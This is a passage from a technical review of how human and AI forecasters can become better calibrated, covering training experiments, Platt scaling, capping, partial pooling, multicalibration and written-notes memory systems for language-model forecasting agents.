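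Forecasters unsurprisingly learn little from bare outcomes. A correct forecast of 80% fails one time in five, so a single failure is almost no evidence that the forecast was too high. But Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found a more favorable result for forecasts of stock prices. Calibration improved in every group, including the one that got only bare outcomes. Overall skill, however, improved only in the groups that got either a performance report or outcomes in the same format as the forecasts. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

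### Calibration and discrimination need different lessons

Stone and Opel (2000) make the clearest comparison in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. After 100 slides, one group got a personal report on its calibration, another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. All the groups then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results for the harder half of the slides, before and after training.

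| | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration report | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Lecture | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| No training | 0.188 → 0.168 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

The report reduced overconfidence and the lecture improved discrimination, but neither did both. Only the lecture improved the Brier score significantly more than no training did. On the easier slides, the lecture also raised the students' overconfidence from 4 points to 11, because their confidence increased more than their accuracy did.

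### When people learn only to be less confident

People who become less overconfident may have become better at judging when they are right, or may just have lowered all their probabilities. Most experiments can't distinguish the two, because their subjects start out overconfident on everything. Kelly and Mandel were able to by luck. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial calibration course of three to four hours, using questions about the populations of cities. The analysts turned out to be overconfident when they gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, but underconfident when they judged statements true or false and said how confident they were.

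After the course, the analysts were less confident on both tasks. This improved their calibration on the ranges but made them more underconfident on the statements. Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mostly shifted the analysts toward lower confidence. This may be partly because the course spent much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence. The study had no untrained comparison group.

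The reported averages imply that after training the analysts were still underconfident by at least 12 points on the statements and overconfident by about 14 points or more on the ranges. These errors nearly cancelled when the two tasks were averaged together, so overall overconfidence fell from 0.21 to 0.01. A forecaster that checked only its overall calibration would miss opposite errors like these.

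Another recent experiment, which used real forecasts, had a more encouraging result. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts of college football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. All the forecasts were about one sport, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help in other subjects.

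### The Good Judgment Project

The largest body of evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the first superforecasters during tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported that training in probability, working in teams, and "tracking" (putting the best forecasters together in elite teams) improved accuracy. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events over two years. Training, teamwork, cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy, and differences in skill between people were surprisingly consistent over time.

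These results are weaker evidence about learning from a record than they first appear. The project's training taught several techniques at once in a short tutorial, so the gains may come more from the teaching than from what people learned from their own scores, although Kelly and Mandel count the project among the evidence that performance feedback improves calibration. The gains themselves are also somewhat disputed. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyzed the tournament data with a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability, and argues that differences in method that the original analysis did not control for affected the conclusions about teams and training.

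The project gives better evidence that a record can identify good forecasters. People chosen for their excellent scores should do worse the following year because of regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, found that superforecasters did not show this expected decline two years in a row. Working in elite teams may have helped them, so the result doesn't isolate individual skill. It also concerns overall accuracy, not accuracy in each category. If the 199 events were split into twenty categories, someone who answered questions on all of them would have only about ten outcomes per category, far too few to show where they were weak.

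### Two conditions for trustworthy expertise

Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied how experienced professionals use intuition successfully. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined where each view holds. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn its regularities.

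A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player often loses a hand, but some ways of playing reliably win more than others. The second condition also depends partly on the first. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. When it isn't, people may draw lessons from a run of luck.

A subject can meet one condition and fail the other. Tomorrow's rain meets both. Apple's share price on a given date fails the first, because outcomes arrive daily but contain little that would help with the next forecast. A forecaster can learn to be calibrated on it but can improve little in discrimination, so it may as well use a base rate. Border changes over 25 years are partly predictable, since forecasters beat the base rate on them in the study by Tetlock and colleagues described earlier, but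 few people make enough such forecasts to learn from the outcomes. A poor record on such questions, or no record, therefore doesn't prove that they are unpredictable.

Kahneman and Klein also claim that people often do not notice where their skill ends. A psychotherapist, for example, sees at once how a client reacts to a remark, but may never find out how the client is doing ten years later. She could become skilled at predicting reactions and feel just as sure when predicting long-term outcomes.

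Stone and Opel's figures support the claim. Before training, the students who later received a calibration report were on average about 75% confident on the hard slides and 77% on the easy ones, but they got 56% and 73% right. They hardly noticed the 17-point difference in their accuracy. After the report, their confidence fell to about 69% and 72%, while their accuracy was 58% and 75%, so they still barely distinguished between the two kinds of slide. The test was hard because Stone and Opel chose hard slides that had misled other students, and the pictures may have contained no sign of the difficulty. The report also pooled all the slides, so the students could not have learned from it which kind they were worse at.

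Even the Denver weather forecasters, who were good at judging how often they would be wrong overall, were less good at judging on which days. They gave wider ranges on days when they felt less certain, but their errors on those days were only slightly larger.

### Which findings could carry over to a language model

The separation between calibration and discrimination should apply fully to AI forecasters, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. A report that a forecaster is overconfident by 10 points contains no information about which events will happen, whether a person or an AI reads it.

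Models probably overgeneralize caution too. Telling a model in its instructions that it has been overconfident may lower its confidence everywhere, including in categories where it was already too cautious. Kelly and Mandel's design would detect this if the test included at least one category in which the model starts out underconfident. The art-history lecture suggests also checking calibration again after giving a model better information about a subject. The information may improve the model's discrimination but worsen its calibration, so a correction fitted earlier may no longer be right.

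Other findings depend on human memory. People may need someone else to summarize their results because they can't keep an accurate tally of hundreds of forecasts, but a program can compute a summary from a model's stored forecasts. A person who has read one good report remembers the lesson, at least for a while. Kelly and Mandel's analysts typically took the second test a day after the course, so the study provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts. Past results don't affect the next forecast of a model with fixed weights unless someone gives it the record, adjusts its output or trains it on the outcomes.

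Human forecasters' motives are the least likely part to transfer directly to AI. Kelly and Mandel cite evidence that intelligence analysts are most underconfident when they are likely to face high pressure to account for their judgments, and suggest that vagueness can help them avoid blame. A language model has no career to protect, though its training could reward a similar habit. Overconfidence in people may also come from how they justify an answer. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) investigated whether people focus on evidence for their chosen answer and disregard evidence against it. A forecasting agent that writes out its reasoning could do the same without any human motive, but only experiments on models can show whether it does.

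Kahneman and Klein's first condition concerns the world and applies to any forecaster. The second applies differently to a model, which can answer hundreds of questions in a day but has to wait as long as anyone else for the outcomes. This wait matters because, as Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, a forecaster who knows the outcomes of all previous events when making each forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, a forecaster should expect this only if it regards the events as independent. A model that forecasts 500 questions in one sitting sees no outcomes between forecasts. If many of the questions depend on the same election, it cannot use the first outcome to correct its later forecasts.

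## Correcting probabilities with a formula fitted to past outcomes

A program can correct a model's new forecasts with a rule learned from its old ones. The rule in the first section replaced each stated probability with the share of past forecasts at that probability that came true. That rule needs many forecasts at every probability, which few records have. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, fits only two numbers for the whole range of probabilities.

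### Platt scaling step by step

The method works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p ÷ (1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 10% has −2.2. The correction takes three steps:

1. Convert the stated probability p to log-odds, L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).
2. Multiply by a slope a and add an intercept b, which gives aL + b.
3. Convert the result back to a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(aL + b)).

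The developer chooses the slope and intercept that give the best score, usually log loss, on resolved questions. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every forecast unchanged.

When the intercept is 0, the correction raises the odds to the power of the slope. A forecast of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. A slope of 0.5 takes the square root of those odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. A slope of 2 squares the odds, so it turns 75% into 90%. Slopes below 1 therefore suit a forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme, and slopes above 1 suit one whose probabilities are too close to 50%.

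The intercept moves all probabilities in the same direction. Category B in the first section needed only this adjustment. Its forecasts of 90% should have been 80% and its forecasts of 60% should have been 40%. Both changes multiply the odds by 4/9, so the right correction is a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.81. A slope alone could not have corrected these forecasts, because it can move 60% towards 50% but never past it.

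A correction with a positive slope keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination, but it can reveal discrimination that poor calibration was hiding. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested four language models on whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. By one definition, 94% of the trials were, and a constant forecast scored 0.057, which none of the models beat. After Platt scaling, the models scored between 0.041 and 0.055, 4% to 28% better than the constant forecast, so their original forecasts had already ranked the trials usefully.

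### How well it has worked on forecasts

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. The binary gain is about as large as the superforecasters' margin over the market on ForecastBench. But the figures combine the two quarters, so they are not evidence that a formula fitted in one quarter would have worked in the next.

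The best-documented case is a system from a research lab at the investment firm Bridgewater, described in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025). Ten agents research each question separately, a supervising agent tries to settle their disagreements, and a final step applies Platt scaling with an intercept of 0 and a slope of √3, or about 1.73. This turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%. Alur and colleagues chose a slope above 1 because they found that language models hedge. They took the exact value from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it to their own data, to avoid tailoring it to the benchmarks they reported.

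The table compares this fixed slope with fitted ones, and adds a later test of the same slope on another forecaster.

| Slope | Questions | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| √3, fixed in advance | 498 from ForecastBench, July 2024 | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |
| Fitted to the other questions in the set | same | 0.1140 | 0.1071 |
| Fitted to a different benchmark | same | 0.1140 | 0.1104 |
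| √3, fixed in advance | 1,587 from ForecastBench, May to July 2026 | 0.1517 | 0.1542 |

On the 2024 questions, the fixed slope did almost as well as one fitted to the same set. A slope fitted to another benchmark gave only a little over half the gain, so a correction may work less well on a different set of questions. Isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never goes down, did worse than Platt scaling whether it was fitted to the same set (0.1097) or to the other benchmark (0.1134). Because it is more flexible, it seems to have fitted some of the noise.

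This test used only events that had already happened. The last row of the table comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which applied the slope of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1 on newer questions. The score got slightly worse. The paper did not test whether the loss was statistically significant, but the earlier gain of 0.0064 clearly did not carry over. Multiplying every forecast by the same factor below 1 improved the score slightly, which suggests that being too high was a bigger problem for these forecasts than being too cautious.

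The reason for the slope is also uncertain. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to hedge. But they also found that a slope of 1.72 would most improve the superforecasters' median forecasts, and the superforecasters had no such training. A simpler explanation for both cases, at least in part, is that combining several forecasts tends to pull the result towards the middle. If two runs say 95% and a third finds nothing and says 50%, the average is 80%. A single run has no such pull to undo, and a slope above 1 also magnifies its random errors. Those errors were substantial for GPT-5.1, since averaging ten runs improved its score to 0.1417.

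Two of the published examples of hedging show that a formula adjusts forecasts whether or not they need it. In one, the question was whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would last another month. The model estimated a 0.13% chance that the record would fall in any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. The slope of √3 raises that to 99.8%, which is probably closer to the truth. In the other, the question was whether a corporate bond index would rise over a month. The model put the historical base rate at about 61% and answered 60%, which the correction raises to 67%. The record stood and the index rose, so the correction improved both scores, but the second forecast had hardly needed correcting because it was already close to the base rate.

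Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the reasoning behind a forecast helps a learned correction. They trained a small model on questions from before the test period to revise groups of related forecasts. The model improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given the forecaster's written reasoning, but by only 2.7% when given just the questions and probabilities. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the written reasoning, which a formula applied to the probability does not use.

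### Capping extreme forecasts

A cap is a cruder correction that replaces any forecast beyond a chosen limit with that limit. The agent in Murphy's study, for example, cannot submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%.

After its fall 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, 38% capped their forecasts, and capping had a correlation of 0.48 with the score, the strongest of any practice in the survey. But the top 15 winners were only somewhat more likely to use a cap than the other 14 (seven compared with four). Because the survey covered many practices, luck probably explains part of capping's lead over the others. Careful developers may also be more likely both to add a cap and to do well for other reasons. The tournament was live, so the bots were forecasting events that had not yet happened, but the survey did not compare the same bot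 with and without a cap.

Capping extreme probabilities could plausibly improve a bot's results, especially under the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses. Suppose a bot forecasts 99.9% and a cap lowers this to 98%. The cap lowers the bot's score by 2 points if the event happens and raises it by 300 if it doesn't. Capping therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 such forecasts is wrong, and a bot that sometimes misreads a question or relies on an outdated article could easily be wrong that often. Under the Brier score, the cap improves the score of a wrong forecast by only 0.038, and it helps on average if more than about one in 95 is wrong.

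Capping and a slope above 1 move extreme forecasts in opposite directions, but they are compatible. In the tests by Alur and colleagues, the largest gains from the slope came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. A forecaster's probabilities can be too close to 50% in those ranges and still occasionally be badly wrong near 0% or 100%.

### Why one correction can do harm

A single formula applies the same correction to every category of question, even if the forecaster errs differently in each. Suppose that in one category it gives 75% when the true chance is 90%, and 25% when the true chance is 10%. In another, it gives 90% when the true chance is 75%, and 10% when the true chance is 25%. In log odds, the first category needs a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 0.5.

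| | Hedged category | Overconfident category |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability (true chance) | 75% (90%) | 90% (75%) |
| Right slope | 2 | 0.5 |
| Brier score uncorrected | 0.113 | 0.210 |
| Brier score with a slope of √3 | 0.091 | 0.240 |
| Brier score with the right slope | 0.090 | 0.188 |

If the categories are equally large, the single slope that gives the best average Brier score is almost exactly 1, so a developer who fitted one correction to all the questions would conclude that the forecaster needed none. A slope of √3 would improve the average score only if more than about 58% of the questions came from the hedged category, and even then it would worsen the forecasts in the other. A correction that helps with one mix of questions could therefore do harm when the mix changes, even if the forecaster stays the same.

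Language models make opposite errors on different kinds of question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found them overconfident on logical reasoning and on detecting false statements, but underconfident on science questions and an English exam. *Zuse* (2026), on a decision model for European languages, reports a low calibration error when all its tests are pooled. The error averaged across individual sources of questions was more than twice as large, because overconfidence on quizzes and underconfidence on grammar cancelled out in the pooled figure. The slope that best corrected each source ranged from about 0.4 to 4, and one shared correction reduced the error on only 7 of 11 sources. The errors depended much more on the type of task than on the language, so sorting the record by language would have hidden most of the pattern.

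Neither study used forecasting questions, but Murphy found a similar pattern on ForecastBench. His system was overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from the economic database DBnomics. The difference may come partly from the system's design, because a statistical tool answered the DBnomics questions without the language model.

### A separate fit for each category

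The obvious remedy is to fit a slope and an intercept for each category. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) did this for predictions in three areas of biology, fitting on some cases in each area and scoring on others from the same area. The Brier scores of four models without special training improved by 0.077 to 0.102, while the models' ranking of the cases barely changed. The paper treats these gains as an upper limit because the method needs known outcomes from the same area. A forecaster with a record has such outcomes, but from an earlier period than the questions it must answer next.

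A formula may not need many past outcomes to fit if the error is large. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates how likely a language model's answers are to be right. Fitting to about 100 labelled examples from an unfamiliar domain cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, but it did not restore the discrimination (the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones) lost in moving to that domain.

The slope is harder to estimate in small categories. With 25 resolved questions and forecasts of 70% or 30%, it has a standard error of about 0.5. A fitted slope of 0.5 would then be only one standard error from a slope of 1, which means no correction.

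### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between one correction for everything and a separate one for each category. It averages the two estimates, with a weight on the category's own estimate of

n ÷ (n + k),

where n is the number of resolved questions in the category and k is a constant that determines how quickly the category's own record takes over.

Suppose all the questions together suggest a slope of 1.5, one category's own questions suggest 0.5, and k is 50.

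| Resolved questions in the category | Weight on its own slope | Slope used | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 96% |
| 25 | 0.33 | 1.17 | 93% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 82% |

A new category starts with the general correction. After 50 questions, the general correction and the one estimated from the category's own record happen to cancel out. After 200, the category's own record outweighs the general correction.

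The best k depends on how much the categories really differ. If luck gives a single question's result a standard deviation of s, and the categories' true values have a standard deviation of t, then k should be s² ÷ t². In the earlier example of twenty categories, s is 0.25 and t is 0.02, so k is about 156. With 100 questions in each category, the weight is 0.39. This is also the fraction of the worst category's apparent weakness that was real (0.023 out of 0.06), so partial pooling corrects for regression to the mean.

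Murphy used a version of this idea. His correction uses one slope for all questions and adjusts the intercept for each source, with a penalty that keeps the adjustments small unless the data clearly support them. He found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Preliminary tests on another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains, slightly larger with the source adjustments than without. These gains may be overstated, because his test left out one forecast at a time and could keep forecasts of the same question at other horizons in the fitting data. Adjusting the intercept can fix a source whose forecasts are too high or too low, but a source whose forecasts are too extreme in both directions needs its own slope, which this correction doesn't provide.

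*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) applies partial pooling to a related problem: how much weight to give a language model when an outside forecast, such as a market price, a crowd forecast or a statistical forecast, is already available. The paper divides 4,974 questions into nine categories by source and sets k at 50. It tests the method on the questions in date order, using only outcomes known at each forecast date, though the language models' forecasts were generated retrospectively. Combining the language model and outside forecasts did 3.35% better than the recalibrated outside forecasts alone, even though the best language model by itself did 25% worse than them.

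Most of that gain came from adding the models at all, and less from varying their weights by category. A formula in the paper explains why. With a single model, separate weights reduce the Brier score by the average, over categories, of

A(λ − λ₀)²,

where A is the mean squared difference between the model's forecast and the outside one, λ is the best weight on the model in that category, and λ₀ is the best single weight for all categories. If the two forecasts typically differ by 20 points, and the best weights are 0.1 in half the questions and 0.5 in the other half, the gain is 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.0016. Differences between categories have to be large before separate weights are worth the extra noise of estimating them.

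Tiwari and colleagues also found that the model could add only about half as much to an outside forecast if it had been shown that forecast. This is another reason for a forecaster to log its own forecast before seeing the market price.

### Multicalibration

Categories usually overlap. A question about whether a central bank will cut rates within a year belongs to economics and also to the long-horizon questions, and separate fits would give it two different corrections. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a solution in 2018, called multicalibration. It requires the forecasts to be approximately calibrated within every category on a list, including categories that overlap. In outline, the algorithm works as follows:

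1. List the categories and divide the probabilities into narrow ranges.
2. For each category and range, compare the average forecast with the share of events that happened.
3. If a gap exceeds a set tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, shift every forecast in that category and range by the gap.
4. Repeat with the new forecasts until no sufficiently large group has a gap above the tolerance.

A new question then goes through the same series of shifts.

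For example, a forecaster might give a probability of 70% on each of 400 questions, and 70% of the events happen, so the overall record looks perfect. Half the questions are about economics, and half of those have a long horizon, as do half of the others. The events happen 50% of the time for long-horizon economics questions, 90% for short-horizon questions on other subjects, and 70% for the two remaining groups. The check by subject lowers the economics forecasts to 60% and raises the rest to 80%. Among the forecasts now at 60%, long-horizon events happened 50% of the time and short-horizon ones 70%, so the check by horizon moves the forecasts to those rates. Doing the same for the forecasts at 80% gives all four groups the right probability and improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19.

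The process has to end because shifting a group's probabilities by a gap of Δ lowers that group's Brier score by Δ², and the score can't fall below zero. With a tolerance of 0.05 and groups no smaller than 2% of the questions, each shift lowers the overall score by at least 0.00005. A forecaster that starts with a score of 0.2 can therefore make at most 4,000 shifts, and normally makes far fewer.

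This improvement is guaranteed only on the questions used to calculate the shifts. With 2,000 questions split into twenty separate categories and ten ranges of probability, an average group has ten questions and a standard error of about 15 points, three times the tolerance, so most of the shifts would be noise. *MCGrad* (2025), a method that Meta uses on hundreds of machine-learning models, was developed partly to address the risk of overfitting and the difficulty of choosing categories in advance. Those models make over a million predictions per second, whereas a forecaster may collect only a few hundred outcomes in a season.

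Researchers have recently applied multicalibration to language models, but for tasks other than forecasting. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) uses it to estimate how far to trust a model's answers on topics such as medicine. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses it to correct models that compare the quality of two answers. Of the three methods it tested, MCGrad, which searches for the miscalibrated groups itself, matched or beat the other two on every dataset. People can label data for these tasks as fast as they can grade answers, whereas a forecaster's record grows slowly, so these results are weak evidence of how well multicalibration would work in forecasting.

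### Calibration without any knowledge of the subject

All the methods so far assume that future questions will resemble past ones. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that calibration is possible without this assumption. Their forecaster makes one forecast at a time and learns each outcome before making the next. Over a long enough run, its calibration error shrinks towards zero for any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent who knows the method picks the outcomes to make it fail.

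The forecaster achieves this by choosing at random between nearby probabilities. In one version, it can forecast only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and it keeps a running total of the error at each value. If some value has no accumulated error, it uses that one. Otherwise, there must be two neighboring values, such as 60% and 70%, where events have happened more often than forecast at the lower value and less often than forecast at the higher one. The forecaster picks between them with odds that make the expected effects on the two errors nearly cancel, whether or not the event happens. The opponent can't exploit the choice without knowing the result of the random draw in advance.

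The procedure does not use the content of the questions, so its guarantee cannot imply skill. If it rains every second day, a forecaster that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while one that uses the pattern can score a perfect 0. Developers can preserve a model's ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones by running the procedure separately for each range of the model's forecasts, but each range then needs its own long run of outcomes.

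The guarantee also covers only the record as a whole. If a kind of event always happens in one year and never in the next, a forecaster that assigns it a 50% probability throughout is perfectly calibrated over the two years but off by 50 points in each.

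## Letting an agent write down lessons from resolved questions

Once a question resolves, a language model reviews its own reasoning, writes down what it should have done, and reads that advice before it forecasts something similar. The advice might be to check an injury report or to distrust a headline. A correction formula can't provide this kind of guidance because it only adjusts the forecast after the agent has finished its work. With written lessons, the model's weights stay the same, and anyone can read what the agent has supposedly learned.

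Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known version of this method. An agent that fails a task writes a short reflection on the failure and reads it on later attempts. A forecaster can't usefully retry a question whose outcome it knows, so its reflections help only if the lessons carry over to different events.

In the test by Tao and colleagues, notes on open questions mainly made the forecasts steadier. Such notes can't show an agent how well it forecasts, because they contain no outcomes. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast-Dojo* that a notebook of this kind cut research costs by a median of 24% but improved the Brier score of only 6 of 12 models.

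### How ForecastCompass keeps its notes

ForecastCompass, the system by Chang and colleagues, keeps separate notes for each kind of question. It works in a weekly cycle:

1. A language model assigns each question to a subcategory, such as "team sports match winner", or creates a new subcategory if none fits.
2. The agent reads the notes for that subcategory. One part lists factors that help to predict such events, with their usual effect on the probability and common mistakes. The other part covers reasoning, including when to be more or less confident.
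3. The agent chooses up to five factors to investigate, searches for material from at least a week before the question resolves, and makes its forecast.
4. After the outcome is known, the agent answers the question again with no date limit on its searches. This produces a retrospective account.
5. A model compares the two accounts with the outcome and suggests changes to the notes. It merges the suggestions within each subcategory, keeps points that came up in at least two events, and rewrites the notes. It goes through this step two or three times.

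Chang and colleagues tell the model not to record outcomes, exact dates or conclusions about particular teams or people, so that the notes don't become a list of answers. A second model agreed with 88% to 94% of the subcategories assigned to questions, so up to one question in eight may get the wrong notes.

The paper prints two of the learned notes. Under the one for sports matches, the agent should start from the betting market's probabilities, after removing the bookmaker's margin, and move away from them when few people are betting or independent evidence is strong. If a key player may be injured, the agent should forecast each case separately. It should also adjust moderately for home advantage and travel, and never give a forecast of exactly 0 or 100%.

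The other note is for questions about whether a commodity price will pass a threshold by a given date. The agent should start from the latest official price, estimate a single distribution for the final price, and use it to calculate the probability of passing each threshold. It should give weight to a refinery outage or a political crisis only if the event can affect the price before the deadline, and it should not count several related signals as independent evidence.

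This is good advice, but an experienced forecaster could have written most of it without seeing any of the agent's results.

### Scores with and without notes

Chang and colleagues tested two models on four weeks of questions from Prophet Arena and FutureX, another live benchmark. They compared ForecastCompass with Reflexion and three general memory systems. Mem0 stores snippets from past forecasts, A-Mem stores whole past forecasts as experiences, and Graphiti stores facts as a network. All the agents, including the one with no memory, began by breaking the question into factors. The Brier scores in this table and the rest of this section use Brier's original scale, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no question.

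| Memory | GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | GPT-5-mini, FutureX | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.241 | 0.202 | 0.266 |
| Reflexion | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Mem0 | 0.149 | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.272 |
| A-Mem | 0.109 | 0.194 | 0.204 | 0.269 |
| Graphiti | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.275 |
| ForecastCompass, first notes only | 0.083 | 0.203 | 0.134 | 0.243 |
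| ForecastCompass, weekly updates | 0.075 | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.216 |

With GPT-5-mini, ForecastCompass halved the score (lower is better) on Prophet Arena and cut it by 22% on FutureX. Chang and colleagues resampled the questions to estimate the role of luck, and the 95% interval for the improvement was 0.056 to 0.092 on Prophet Arena and 0.002 to 0.044 on FutureX. In six more weeks of FutureX, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.196 with the notes and 0.227 without. It did better with the notes in all six weeks, so the benefit on FutureX is probably real, though it may be small.

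Resampling questions doesn't show how much the results vary with chance differences in how the model words its notes. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined two other systems that learn through written memory. Those systems' results varied a lot between repeated runs and depended on task order.

Reflexion did not help GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena. When Chang and colleagues also gave Reflexion the retrospective accounts that ForecastCompass uses, its score improved only to 0.138 on Prophet Arena and from 0.203 to 0.198 on FutureX. The accounts therefore explain little of ForecastCompass's lead. The rest must come from how ForecastCompass organizes and rewrites the lessons, or from luck.

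Chang and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini on FutureX with each half of the notes removed in turn. The agent scored 0.205 with only the notes on factors and 0.207 with only those on reasoning. Each half alone gave about two-thirds of the full improvement, so the two halves overlap considerably.

Better calibration probably explains only part of the gain on Prophet Arena. Without memory, the average gap between GPT-5-mini's confidence and its accuracy was 11 percentage points. If the gap had been the same for every forecast, removing it would have improved the score by about 0.026 on yes-or-no questions, much less than the 0.075 that ForecastCompass gained. The notes seem to have improved discrimination too, perhaps by leading the agent to better sources, such as betting odds. The paper doesn't include a Platt correction fitted to the same past weeks, which would have shown how much a formula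 could achieve.

### How much weekly updating adds

The agent wrote its first notes from week 0, a week of resolved questions before the test. The versions with and without weekly updates therefore used the same notes in week 1. Chang and colleagues also used week 1 to choose how many times to rewrite the notes, so that week's scores make the method look better than it is. For these reasons, the next table averages only weeks 2 to 4.

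| Model and benchmark | No memory | First notes only | Weekly updates | Share of the gain from updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.157 | 0.089 | 0.078 | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.218 | 0.197 | 0.175 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.212 | 0.137 | 0.116 | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.245 | 0.231 | 0.195 | 71% |

On Prophet Arena, most of the benefit came from the first set of notes. Updating the notes mattered more on FutureX, but the other systems were also more competitive there. Over these three weeks, A-Mem with GPT-5-mini scored 0.179, almost as good as ForecastCompass's score.

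The number of rewrites greatly affected the score. Without notes, GPT-5-mini scored 0.130 in week 1 of Prophet Arena. With notes based on the same week-0 outcomes, it scored 0.135 after one rewrite, 0.114 after two, 0.064 after three and 0.087 after four. The wording of the notes changed the score far more than the later outcomes did.

Chang and colleagues also could not reliably pick good notes by testing them on recent questions. They tried three versions on a fifth of the FutureX questions from week 4. The version that scored best on those questions (0.142) scored worst of the three in week 5 (0.240). An agent without notes would have scored 0.225. Chang and colleagues attribute this to changes in the topics from week to week, but a fifth of one week's questions is also a very small sample.

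If the agent kept learning from its growing record, its lead over the agent without memory should have widened. On FutureX, GPT-5-mini's lead averaged 0.042 in weeks 2 to 4 but only 0.030 in weeks 5 to 10. The questions changed every week, so this is only weak evidence that the learning levelled off.

Even the first notes drew on outcomes, so comparing forecasts made with them to forecasts made without notes doesn't isolate what the agent learned from its record. Isolating that would require also testing advice that the model writes for each subcategory from general knowledge, before it sees any results. If that advice helped as much, the benefit would come from having a checklist.

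### Recurring questions and possible leaks

Notes on a subcategory are most useful when similar questions recur. Many questions on Prophet Arena belong to such series, including match winners, music charts and inflation thresholds. FutureX has a wider mix of formats. They include choosing one or several options, ranking, and predicting numbers, according to *ForeDreamer* (2026), a paper on another memory system for forecasting. The larger gains on Prophet Arena fit the idea that notes help mainly with recurring series.

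Chang and colleagues could test this idea with data they already have, but they don't report scores by subcategory. A question in a new subcategory has no notes, while others have weeks of notes, so the gain should grow with the number of similar questions already resolved. The paper's list of subcategories also shows how easily a record can fragment. Eight of them, including "season wins threshold" and "season wins thresholds", have almost the same meaning and cover how many games a team will win in a season. If the model stores related outcomes under different names, each set of notes is based on less evidence than it could be.

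The scores on Prophet Arena also look surprisingly good for forecasts made with week-old information. By the paper's definition of the Brier score, a calibrated forecaster that averages 0.075 must typically be about 96% sure of the answer. That is possible if most questions had one very likely answer, but the paper reports no market prices or base rates for comparison.

GPT-5-mini did better with the notes than when it could search for material published after the outcome. With that search it scored 0.109, although an agent that finds the answer should score close to zero. Chang and colleagues suggest that hindsight may make it overconfident, but it evidently also failed to find or accept many of the answers. Its retrospective accounts therefore may not reliably show what the original forecast missed.

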